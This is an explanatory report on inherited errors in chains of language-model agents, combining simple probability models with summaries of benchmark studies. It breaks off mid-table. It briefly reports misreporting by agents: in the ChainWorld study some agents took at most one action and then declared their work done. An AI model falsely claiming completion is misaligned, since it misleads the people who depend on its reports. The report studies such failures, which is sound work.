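# Inherited errors in chains of language-model agents: can a stronger model make up for bad inputs?

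## What is a chain of agents, and how does one stage's mistake become another's input?

A chain of agents is a fixed sequence of language-model programs in which each program after the first works from the output of an earlier one. Companies build such chains to review documents, write and test software, handle orders and draft research reports. If a program near the start makes a mistake, later programs take that mistake as input, so the final result can be wrong even if they all did their own jobs correctly.

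A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word. On its own it only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when developers add software that turns its text into actions, such as searching a database or running code, and feeds the results back to it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this software scaffolding in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent more briefly in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) as a model using tools in a loop.

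An agent in the full sense chooses its own next step. In a workflow, ordinary program code fixes the order of the steps, and the model only supplies the content of each one. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes this distinction and describes the simplest workflow, prompt chaining, as a sequence in which each model call processes the output of the previous one. The distinction matters little for the spread of errors because, as Reid and colleagues note, error cascades occur in workflows too. A chain can therefore consist of bare model calls, agents, or a mixture. Each call or agent is a *stage*. Earlier stages are *upstream* and later ones are *downstream*. A *handoff* is the point where one stage's output becomes the next one's input.

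### Why builders split the work

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its answers can get worse as the window fills. AWS's *Workflow for prompt chaining* recommends a chain when a task exceeds the context window or reasoning depth of a single call, and gives document review as a typical use. Another reason to divide work between agents is to give them separate roles. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, says that an agent with 20 or more tools struggles to pick the right one, and that some jobs need conflicting instructions, such as being patient in support work and critical in code review.

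A builder can save money by sending easy steps to a small, cheap model and keeping the expensive one for hard steps. But by Anthropic's count, several agents together typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for) as a single agent on the same task. The extra spending can improve results. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with helpers running Claude Sonnet 4 beat a lone Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Those helpers searched in parallel, though. Anthropic is much less positive about dividing sequential work among agents, because the planning, writing and testing of one software feature share too much context to split well.

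Stronger models have also weakened the case for splitting a task among agents. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reran popular multi-agent designs and found that their advantage over a single agent was smaller with Gemini 2.0 Flash than with the original ChatGPT models. Some chains in use today are probably unnecessary, but others will remain because the documents are too long for one call or because different departments own the steps, as when a personnel agent must tell a finance agent to set up a new employee's pay.

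### What passes at a handoff

In a chain of agents, each agent usually passes the next a short message. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent looks up a customer's order history of more than 2,000 tokens and passes on a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. The summary is deliberately short to keep the next agent's context clean, but that agent then works from whatever the summary contains, right or wrong. Anthropic compares the gradual loss of detail to a game of telephone.

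Chains differ in what each stage can see besides the previous stage's message. In a *strict chain*, each stage after the first sees only that message. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes pipelines of this kind built with the popular frameworks LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, in which each agent receives its predecessor's text without source documents, a confidence score or a record of where the text came from. In the system that *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models, every agent receives the original prompt and the outputs of all the agents before it. Anthropic has helper agents save their work to files and pass on a reference, so that the full version is still available after the handoff.

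### A wrong number in a contract

For example, an imaginary company pays its suppliers through a strict chain of three agents. The first reads the contract and reports the total, the second subtracts an agreed 10% discount, and the third writes the payment order. The contract total is $4,200, but the first agent swaps two digits and reports $2,400.

| Stage | Input | Task | Actual output | Correct output |
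|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader agent | The contract | Copy the total | $2,400 | $4,200 |
| Discount agent | The reader's message | Subtract 10% | $2,160 | $3,780 |
| Payment agent | The discount agent's message | Write the order | Pay $2,160 | Pay $3,780 |

The supplier gets $1,620 too little, and two of the three agents did exactly what their builders asked of them.

The reader's mistake is a *fresh error*, one that a stage makes even though its input was correct. The message "$2,400" is a *contaminated input* for the discount agent, meaning an input that contains an error from upstream. The $2,160 figure and the payment order are *inherited errors*, wrong outputs that result from a contaminated input. A stage can pass on an inherited error and still appear reliable when judged on its own work alone. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) traces such a case in a set of school-level mathematics problems, where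 one agent misinterpreted a step and later agents successively adopted the misreading.

New errors can arise at any stage, even when the input is correct. In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the second agent got some medical exam questions wrong even though the first had answered them correctly; the models were small, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Whether an error spreads also depends on where it occurs. If the payment agent had mistyped a correct $3,780 as $3,870, the order would be wrong, but no later stage would inherit the error. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found that six of the seven errors that Llama 3.3 70B made in four-step chains fell on the last step, so the model looked immune to inherited error until it ran longer chains, in which later steps could inherit its mistakes.

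Now suppose the company buys a better calculator. The old discount agent got its arithmetic right in 95 runs out of 100, and the new one does so in 999 out of 1,000. When the reader reports $4,200, the upgrade helps because the second stage rarely adds an error of its own. When the reader reports $2,400, the upgrade raises the share of runs that produce the wrong answer, $2,160, from 95% to 99.9%. The chain can then reach the right answer, $3,780, only if an arithmetic error happens to produce it. A better *reader* could prevent this mistake, because that stage works directly from the contract.

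The contract is the *source*, meaning the original problem, document or data from which the chain's claims should follow. The *provenance* of a claim is where it came from, which includes its source, the steps that changed it and whether anything checked it. The reader agent copied the $2,400 from, say, page one of the contract, and nothing checked it. If this provenance had been passed on with the number, a later stage would have known where to look. In a strict chain it still could not have looked, because only the first stage sees the contract.

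### Why ordinary safeguards miss it

Conventional software often detects its own failures. A program that expects a number and gets a word stops with an error message, and a lost connection triggers a retry. Agent frameworks use similar checks. According to *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026), their guardrails mostly check for failed tools, exhausted retries, low confidence scores and runaway costs. The wrong figure from the contract, $2,400, need not trigger any of these guardrails, because it is a positive number in the right currency and the right field, every tool worked, and the run cost the usual amount.

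Mazhar and colleagues measured how often this happens by taking 32 tasks with attached files from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions for AI assistants, and deliberately corrupting what the system had extracted from the files. For example, they swapped table columns or added scanning noise to text. They then compared 614 corrupted runs with clean runs of the same tasks, using GPT-5-mini, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B. In 15.3% of the corrupted runs, the system went through nearly the same steps as in the clean run, at the same median cost, but reached a wrong result. In one case, a watermark on an image caused entries to go missing from the final list of fractions, even though the same agents ran in the same order.

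In another 39.9% of runs, both the path and the result changed. In 40.3%, the system took a different path but still reached the same result as the clean run. The damage was deliberate, so these rates don't estimate how often working systems fail. A coordinating model also chose which agent went next, and all the agents shared a workspace, so the setup wasn't a strict chain and probably left more room for recovery than the payment agents have.

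Checks on content do catch some errors. In an example from Mazhar and colleagues, a misread table header leads to growth figures larger than the company's total revenue, and a simple test for plausible values would have stopped them. A check like this at a handoff, which can stop or correct a message before the next stage reads it, is called a *gate*. But no plausibility test can tell whether $2,400 should have been $4,200, because a contract could easily have either total, so catching that error requires comparing the number with the contract.

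This report covers accidental errors, not deliberate attacks in which someone plants a false message to steer later agents. Such attacks raise separate security questions.

### Where the concern comes from

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of California, Berkeley, investigated why teams of agents often did barely better than one agent on popular benchmarks. Human experts helped analyse 150 traces, the full logs of a system's run, and sort the failures into 14 kinds. The annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). A language model then applied the scheme to more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks.

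The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) sorts the failures into three groups. Faults of system design, such as an agent disobeying its task specification, made up 44.2% of the failures. Misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring another's input, made up 32.3%, and faults in verifying the work made up 23.5%. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches these groups to places where a check could be added: the instructions each agent gets, the handoffs, and the criteria for accepting the finished work.

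The kind of failure most relevant to inherited errors is missing or incomplete verification, which lets a mistake pass to the next stage undetected. Even systems with a dedicated verifier often made only superficial checks, such as whether a program compiled. Cemri and colleagues conjectured that better base models would not be enough to fix the failures they had catalogued, but the systems they studied ran models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. MAST also sorts failures by kind and does not trace a wrong value from stage to stage, so its percentages do not show what share of failures were inherited. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent keeps its own private context, some MAST failures cannot occur, such as losing the shared conversation history, and new ones appear,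 such as a capability that the other agents never discover.

In the Gradient Institute report, Reid and colleagues call this mechanism cascading reliability failures. Language models have uneven abilities, so an agent may summarise market trends flawlessly but be unable to read a graph reliably. Small changes of wording can alter its behaviour, and the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. A competent agent can therefore err without warning, and the next agent typically accepts the result as a valid premise, where a human colleague might have questioned it. In their example, a forecasting agent at a factory misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". A procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory's schedule, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks.

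The factory is hypothetical, and the report does not measure how often agents accept bad inputs. It also describes errors as growing at each step, but in the contract example the error stays proportionally the same, since $2,400 is 57% of the true total and $2,160 is 57% of the true payment. Instead, more work, and eventually more money, comes to depend on the wrong figure.

In November 2026, *From Local Errors to System Failures* proposed a way to predict how far errors spread through a system from the measured responses of individual agents. The method separates how an upstream error changes an agent's input from how the agent responds to that input. A stronger model can change the response but not the input it receives.

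Two claims build on that difference. The first is that stronger models do not solve the problem of inherited errors. The second, which goes further, is that a chain's reliability depends more on where an input came from and whether a stage can check it against its source than on how capable the models are.

Both claims look obvious in the contract example because the contract is hidden and the wrong number looks normal. Errors in real chains are often easier to recover from, and some evidence suggests that the model matters. Anthropic reports that more capable lead models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, can increasingly judge their helpers' work without a separate verifier. In the experiment by Mazhar and colleagues, GPT-5-mini recovered by a detour in 48.6% of damaged runs and LLaMA-3.1-70B in 35.4%. Many of the controlled experiments used small or older models, so their results are established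 only for those models until someone repeats the experiments on newer ones. The clearest evidence against the first claim would be a chain that regains most of its lost accuracy when its builders replace only a downstream model with a stronger one and keep the same contaminated inputs.

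## How much accuracy should a chain lose in theory?

The simplest estimate multiplies the accuracies of the stages. Suppose each of n stages gives the right output with probability p when its input is correct, and no stage repairs an earlier mistake. The chain is then right with probability pⁿ. With 95% accuracy per stage, a ten-stage chain is right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With 99% accuracy per stage, a ten-stage chain is right about 90% of the time and a hundred-stage chain about 37%.

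Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, use this product rule to argue that reliability has to come from redundancy as well as from better models. They point out that a 100-step workflow fails about one time in ten even if each step is 99.9% reliable. By the same rule, though, a better model that raises every stage from 95% to 99% removes about three quarters of the failures of a ten-stage chain.

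*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) lists the three assumptions behind the rule: the stages err independently, they all have the same error rate, and a single error anywhere makes the final result wrong. Unequal error rates are easy to handle by multiplying the stages' separate accuracies. Violations of the other two assumptions are harder to handle.

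Final answers can be right despite errors along the way. In experiments with GPT-3 and GPT-4, *Faith and Fate* (2023) found at least one error in the written working behind 82.3% of correct answers to multiplications of a four-digit by a two-digit number. This breaks the rule, but it was hardly useful repair, since the models had probably memorised common results.

### Adding repair

Let r be the repair rate, the chance that a stage returns the chain to a correct state after receiving a contaminated input. Let c(t) be the chance that the state is correct after t stages. The state can be correct after the next stage in two ways: it was correct before and the stage kept it correct, or it was contaminated and the stage repaired it. Adding the two gives

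c(t+1) = p × c(t) + r × (1 − c(t)).

Suppose a chain starts from a correct source with p = 0.95 and r = 0.3, so that each stage spoils 5% of the correct states and repairs 30% of the contaminated ones. Accuracy is 95% after one stage, 91.8% after two and 89.6% after three. It levels off at 85.7%, where each stage spoils and repairs the same share of runs, 4.3%. In general, accuracy settles at r/(1 − p + r). With r = 0, it falls towards zero.

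*Faith and Fate* derives the same limit as an upper bound, and argues that the repair rate r should be tiny in tasks where a wrong intermediate value rarely leads to the right answer by luck. The discount agent in the contract example faces such a task once it receives the wrong total, because it can't reread the contract. If it could, its repair rate could be nearly as high as its ordinary accuracy.

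Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested the recursion on eight single models that revise their own answers. Most of the models are small or old by now, and they include Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo. From one round of revision, the researchers measured how often a model kept a right answer (p) and how often it fixed a wrong one (r). The formula then closely predicted accuracy over five rounds. When they set the starting accuracy artificially high or low, the final accuracy was the same, as the formula implies. With p = 0.95 and r = 0.3, each stage shrinks the effect of a bad start by 35%. However, these models saw the question again in every round, whereas a later stage in a strict chain does not see it.

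A single repair rate can also hide errors that later stages can't repair. Suppose each stage has a 1% chance of introducing an error that no later stage can detect, such as a plausible but wrong total. A chain of 100 stages will then be right at most 37% of the time, even if later stages repair every other error.

### Fewer errors or more repair?

The value of raising p or r depends on the length of the chain. The formula gives these accuracies for a few combinations:

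| Accuracy on a correct input (p) | Repair rate (r) | After 2 stages | After 10 stages | After 100 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 90.3% | 59.9% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0% | 98.0% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 95% | 30% | 91.8% | 85.9% | 85.7% |
| 95% | 10% | 90.8% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| 97.5% | 10% | 95.3% | 85.3% | 80.0% |
| 95% | 20% | 91.3% | 81.1% | 80.0% |

Preventing errors helps a short chain more than repairing them, because repair can only begin after an error occurs. At ten stages, a chain with 99% accuracy per stage and no repair still beats one with 95% accuracy per stage and a 30% repair rate. From the sixteenth stage on, the chain with repair is more accurate.

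Long-run accuracy depends only on the ratio of r to the fresh-error rate, 1 − p. The last two rows of the table start from 95% accuracy and 10% repair; one halves the fresh errors and the other doubles the repair rate. Both changes bring long-run accuracy to 80%, but halving the errors gives higher accuracy at every length before that. So a builder who can easily raise r from zero to 30% has a strong reason to do so in a long chain, even if the stages are already good.

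Voting is one way to raise p without a better model. The stage produces several answers and passes on the most common one. Patel and colleagues calculate that five answers, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, produce a wrong majority only about 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that the number of answers needed per stage grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. If each stage has ten possible wrong answers, the correct answer is 50 percentage points likelier than any of them, and the whole chain may have at most a 5% chance of failing, the paper's formula gives 61 answers per stage for a chain of 10 stages and 80 for a chain of 100.

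The proof assumes a correct input at each stage. If the discount agent receives the incorrect input $2,400 and votes, nearly every answer will be $2,160, so the vote will select it. This kind of voting raises p but does not change r.

### What no receiver can recover

The repair rate has a ceiling that does not depend on the model's skill. Suppose a sender reads one of ten equally likely values and passes on only that reading. The sender is right 80% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the other nine values. If the message is "7", there is an 80% chance that the true value is 7 and a 2.2% chance for each alternative. Even an ideal reasoner that receives this message can do no better than repeat "7", which will be right 80% of the time.

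The even spread of errors matters. A sender that reads eight of the ten values perfectly but always swaps 3 and 8 would also be right 80% of the time, but a receiver that knows about the swap could undo every mistake and reach 100%. The receiver's best possible accuracy depends on how much information about the true value survives in the message, which the sender's accuracy alone does not determine.

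Processing a message cannot add information about what the message describes, a general result in information theory called the data processing inequality. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies it to agents by comparing a predictor that sees the full context with one that sees only a message made from that context. The first predictor could write the same message and then do whatever the second would do with it, so its lowest possible error rate is never higher than the second's. The same argument applies at every handoff in a strict chain, so once a message has lost information, no later stage can recover it from the messages alone.

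The inequality limits receivers that have no information beyond the message. A language model nearly always has more, because it learned a great deal about the world in training. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) makes this explicit by letting the best prediction depend on both the message and any background information the agents share.

In the example with ten values, suppose the receiver knows enough to rule out eight of them each time. The receiver should accept the message if it names one of the two remaining values and otherwise pick between them at random, which raises the ceiling from 80% to 89%. A stronger model can legitimately help in this way, since it may know more or infer more from what it knows. For example, a model with some idea of what office cleaning costs could reject a contract total of $4.2 million.

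Background knowledge helps less when it only makes some values more likely than others. The receiver should then reject the message only if another value was more than 36 times as likely beforehand as the one reported, because the message is 80% likely if its value is correct and 2.2% likely if the other value is. A receiver that rejects messages at a lower ratio will spoil more good messages than it repairs bad ones. A model's general knowledge of contracts is unlikely to make $4,200 more than 36 times as likely as $2,400.

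Chu and Shen's experiments separate information that a message has lost from information that the receiver fails to use. In their simplest example, one agent sees which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another sees which one arrived. If each reports only the probability that the two match, both honestly report 50% whatever they see, and no receiver can work out whether the connectors match. On 60 test cases with several product attributes, a standard formula for combining such reports got 44 right, while a reader given the agents' specifications got all 60 right. In nine other tests with Qwen3.5-27B, the loss from sending only probabilities stayed within 0.020 nats of the theoretical loss (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.4 bits).

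The same model sometimes failed even when the message was complete. Given a compressed table of 1,024 entries, it looked up the right entry in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when it was allowed more reasoning. Extra computation can therefore help a model use information it already has, but it doesn't help with the two agents who both report 50%, because their reports leave out the information needed.

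The inequality also compares ideal predictors, and real models use long contexts imperfectly. A model can therefore do better with a short, well-chosen message than with the full context. Tran and Kiela compared single agents with multi-agent systems on equal reasoning budgets, using Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Single agents matched or beat the multi-agent systems at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. *PACE* (2026) lists cases where the limit doesn't apply in practice, including contexts that one agent can't handle well and tasks that need external tools. A tool can bring in new information. If the payment agent could look up the supplier's invoice, it would no longer depend on the reader's message.

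### When errors come together

The product rule's other doubtful assumption is that stages fail independently. Agents built on the same model often find the same inputs difficult, so their errors tend to coincide. This usually makes error-free runs more common than the rule predicts. Suppose two stages each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both are right in 81% of runs. If they always fail in the same runs, both are right in 90%, because the same number of errors falls on fewer runs.

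Maloyan states the general result that an error-free run is at least as likely as the product rule gives if the errors are *positively associated*, a technical condition on all the stages together. For two stages, any positive correlation is enough. For three or more, correlations between pairs do not determine whether an error-free run is more or less likely than the product rule gives.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reach the opposite conclusion. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to complete them. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. Treating long tasks as four times the length of short ones, they predicted that it would solve 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, of long tasks, but it solved only 22.2%. Mistral Nemo solved 12.1% of medium tasks, compared with a prediction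 of 28.6%. They attribute the shortfall to positively correlated errors, since an agent that becomes confused tends to stay confused.

Their mathematical argument for this is wrong. It sets an upper limit on the chance of an error-free run, and that limit falls as the correlation between failures rises. For two steps that each fail 10% of the time, with a covariance of 0.01 between the failures, the limit is 81.1%, but the actual chance is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.01).

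The measurements look different, too, with all ten models in view. This table applies the same fourth-power prediction to each:

| Model | Short tasks solved | Predicted for long tasks | Long tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
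| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, did better than predicted, although several of the gaps are within the margin of error. On medium tasks, six of the ten did worse than predicted. The prediction is unreliable because human working time is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Khanal and colleagues note that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of similar length.

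If an n-step chain really does succeed less often than pⁿ, some steps must have been less accurate on correct inputs than the p in the prediction. The chance of an error-free run always equals the accuracy of the first step, times the accuracy of the second when the first was right, and so on down the chain, whether or not errors are independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) therefore treats pⁿ as a minimum. If no step on a so far correct path errs more often than 1 − p, the chain succeeds at least pⁿ of the time. Staying confused after a mistake can't explain the shortfall, because it only makes repair less likely, and pⁿ is already calculated as if no mistake is ever repaired.

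Long tasks may simply contain harder steps, as one of Khanal and colleagues' results suggests. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones, and those runs had no earlier subtask to inherit an error from.

Fixing the number of steps avoids the problem with human working time. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine older models, the largest being DeepSeek-V3, tasks with a set number of dependent steps. The geometric curve that the product rule predicts fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the hardest task, however, where an agent had to follow a hidden trail of links with a tool, some models' success rates fell much faster. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 links, which would imply 76% with 16, but it succeeded in only 13%. There were probably few runs, but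 chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop. One possible cause is output that the software could not parse as a valid action, which became more common in longer runs.

Mittal also found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concluded that the risk of a new error rises as a run goes on. But the share of correct steps falls in any chain with little repair, even if p stays constant, because more steps inherit an earlier error. To separate new errors from inherited ones, an experimenter has to test each stage on correct inputs, which gives *clean-context accuracy*, and on the chain's own earlier outputs, which gives *free-running accuracy*.

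## How much accuracy do real chains lose, and how much of it is inherited?

Long chains fail more often than short ones, but the success rate of the whole chain isn't enough to determine why. More steps mean more chances for a fresh error. Later steps also have more text to read, which can make a model less accurate even when all of that text is correct. And later steps can inherit earlier mistakes. A builder needs to know which of these is causing the failures because they need different fixes. Trimming the context can help when a model struggles with long text, but it won't correct a wrong contract total from an earlier step.

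An experimenter can separate these causes by running each task twice, once with software correcting the model's earlier outputs before every step (the clean run) and once without (the free run). The *propagation loss* at step t compares clean-context accuracy, p_t, with free-running accuracy, g_t:

L_t = 1 − g_t / p_t.

If a model gets a step right 80% of the time after a correct history and 60% of the time after its own, the loss is 25%, because its earlier mistakes eliminate a quarter of the correct outputs it could have produced at that step. Context length explains little of the difference, since both runs have about the same amount of text to read. Neither accuracy falls automatically as the number of steps grows, because each is measured at a single step.

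### A paired test on small models

In August 2026, *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* reported such paired runs for five open-weight models. Each model starts with a number and must choose the next tool by a rule that depends on whether the number is even or odd. It passes the number to that tool, which returns a new number, and repeats the procedure. If it chooses the wrong tool, it gets a wrong number, which becomes a contaminated input for the next call. One model makes all the calls and sees its own history, so the chain has a single agent.

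The tasks had one, two, four, six or eight calls. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over all the calls in tasks of each length. The last column shows the free-running accuracy the product rule would give if every call had that row's p and no mistake were repaired.

| Calls per task | Clean-context accuracy (p) | Free-running accuracy (g) | Propagation loss (L) | g by the product rule |
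|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% | 14.5% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% | 39.1% | 32.6% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% | 68.6% | 21.5% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 17.4% | 68.0% | 14.7% |

Clean-context accuracy fell by about a fifth between one call and eight, which the researchers attribute to the growing context. Free-running accuracy fell by three quarters. For this model, inherited errors reduced accuracy much more than longer text did. In six-call tasks, they made it fail about two thirds of the calls it could otherwise have got right.

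Another small model, allam-2-7b, had almost the same loss, 68.4%, in six-call tasks. But it tended to apply the even-odd rule backwards, so it was hardly doing the task.

The larger models lost much less accuracy. Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 free-running calls, so it had none to inherit, though its true error rate could be as high as 1% per call, which would matter in a long chain. Llama 3.3 70B had a propagation loss of 19% in six-call tasks, and gpt-oss-120b made one fresh error in the whole experiment. Better models inherited fewer errors here because they made fewer. They rarely received a contaminated input, so the results are weak evidence of how well they would handle one.

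The samples were small because the researchers used a free service with daily limits. Llama 3.1 8B completed 65 six-call tasks and 23 eight-call tasks, Qwen3.6-27B completed 18 six-call tasks, and Llama 3.3 70B completed 12. The 89% interval for Llama 3.3 70B's loss runs from 6% to 35%. The task also tests a narrow skill. All 389 errors that the models made after a correct history were wrong choices of tool, not mistakes in copying the number.

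### A scoring rule that makes repair invisible

After a run had gone wrong, the models got 0 of 869 later calls right. The scoring rule guaranteed this result, so it doesn't show that one early mistake ruins everything after it.

The scorer compared each call with a fixed list of expected calls. Each tool computes its output with constants that the model never sees, so a model that has called the wrong tool cannot work out the number it should have received, and has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching it by luck. A model that noticed and corrected a fifth of its mistakes would therefore produce the same data as one that never corrected any.

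In the earlier contract example, the discount agent receives $2,400 and returns $2,160. This kind of scoring marks that answer wrong, although the agent subtracted 10% correctly. The final amount is wrong, so the supplier is still underpaid, but the score is useless for judging how the agent behaves when its input is wrong.

It also changes the meaning of L. If no call after a mistake can count as correct, free-running accuracy at a step is the clean-context accuracy multiplied by the chance that all earlier calls were right. This is why the product rule comes so close to the measured values in the table. The 68.6% measures how often Llama 3.1 8B had already gone wrong, and it would be much the same for a model with equal p that handled contaminated inputs very well.

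Statistical fitting does not solve this. The researchers fitted a model with a parameter for *severity*, the proportional drop in accuracy when the input is contaminated. Their scoring rule makes severity exactly 1, but the fit gave 0.92 for one language model and 0.73 for the other, and it passed all the usual technical checks. Other studies that estimate severity or repair rates may have the same flaw if they score against a fixed sequence of values that an agent can't reconstruct after a mistake.

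The researchers then rescored the saved outputs, giving credit for any call that continued correctly from the number the model actually had. Severity dropped to 0.149 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.316 for allam-2-7b. So after a mistake, Llama 3.1 8B was about 15% less likely to follow the rule correctly. Most of the apparent drop in accuracy arose because the original scoring expected values that the model could no longer reach after a mistake.

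Even these figures are uncertain, with 89% intervals of 0.021 to 0.268 and 0.066 to 0.503. Contaminated calls also come later in a task, and from runs in which the model has already made a mistake, so some of the drop may be due to harder cases and longer contexts rather than the wrong number itself.

### Longer jobs without a clean run

Most benchmarks of long jobs have no clean run, so experimenters have to compare chains with something else. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compares them with single tasks. The benchmark comes from Postman, which makes software for working with APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from each other. A typical task begins with a failed request, such as a nightly download that a server refused because the login token had expired. The agent has to renew the token, fetch the data and report a particular reading.

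The 19 models passed 92.9% of the single tasks and 74.4% of the chains built from 20 of those tasks. The researchers excluded two of the eleven chains from the second figure because no model ever passed them. Including them lowers it to 60.9%. For both chains, the grader checks steps that the instructions don't mention, but a reference solution does pass. The researchers leave open whether the two chains are badly specified or just very hard.

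The 74.4% is the share of runs that passed a whole chain, not the share of subtasks that succeeded, so it can be compared with the product rule's prediction. Based on each model's success on the single tasks, the rule predicts that 41.4% of the 20-task runs should pass, which is 33 percentage points below the actual rate.

This is weak evidence of repair, because a 20-task chain does not require 20 successes. The agent receives one overall goal, and the grader checks the final answer, the final state of the system and only those earlier steps that later ones depend on. The typical successful run made 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask. Wan and colleagues also suggest that an agent that copes with the early tasks in a given setting tends to cope with the later ones. Like the correlated errors discussed earlier, this would raise the pass rate above the product rule's prediction. The experiment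 does not show how much either explanation contributes.

Of the 219 failed runs on the nine remaining chains, 169 left the system in the correct state and failed only on the final answer, for example because a value was wrong or a field was missing. A mistake in the final answer can't affect later steps, because there are none. The agent may have got some of these answers wrong because it misread something earlier, but not because the system was in a faulty state. But 167 of the 169 occurred in two chains, so the pattern may be specific to those jobs.

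Wan and colleagues also ran every task five times with each model. Every model solved at least 85% of the tasks at least once, but the share solved all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1% across models. Solving a task every time matters more in a chain, because a stage usually gets one attempt and passes on whatever it produces.

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joins tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, into 347 chains of two to four tasks. The agents received either all the instructions at once or one task at a time, with the same limit on total actions in both cases. A chain counts as complete only if every task in it succeeds.

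| Model | Chains completed, all at once | Chains completed, one at a time | Tasks completed, all at once | Tasks completed, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 15% | 31% | 49% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7 | 11% | 17% | 32% | 50% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 5% | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 2% | 18% | 23% |

GPT 5.5 completed 63% of the individual tasks when it received them one at a time. If its successes were independent, it would complete about 27% of chains of these lengths, a little less than its actual 31%, which was the best result. The low completion rate therefore need not mean that errors spread severely through the chains.

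It is unclear why the agent completed only 63% of the tasks. The tasks may simply be hard, the long session may have distracted the agent, or earlier mistakes may have spoiled later work. Siu and colleagues did not run the same tasks singly under the same conditions, so there is no clean-context accuracy for calculating the propagation loss. They also excluded combinations in which one task would destroy something a later one needs, which removed some of the ways errors could spread. Each agent attempted each version of a chain only once. Chain length alone explains little, since GPT 5.5, when given all instructions at once, completed 24% of two-task chains, 4% of three-task chains and 13% of four-task chains.

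A language model sorted 320 of the failed runs by cause and classed 60% as near misses, in which the agent produced the right kind of file but with a wrong value or format. In the one-at-a-time version, another 15% of failures came from agents that took at most one action in later turns and then declared the work done. A near miss is a small failure on a benchmark, but another agent relying on the file would receive one that looked finished and contained an error.

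### Edits that should cancel out

The later tasks in these two benchmarks often don't depend on the results of earlier ones. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests models on DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft Research benchmark in which every edit depends on the ones before it. Models are asked to change a document and then reverse the change. For example, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so software can measure the damage without anyone writing reference answers.

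Each test consisted of ten such round trips, or 20 edits. Every edit took place in a new session that contained the current files and the instruction but no record of earlier work. The test is very close to a strict chain, because the original document is unavailable after the first edit and each session has to rely on the files the previous one produced.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on 310 sets of documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. A perfect copy of the original scores 100.

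| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
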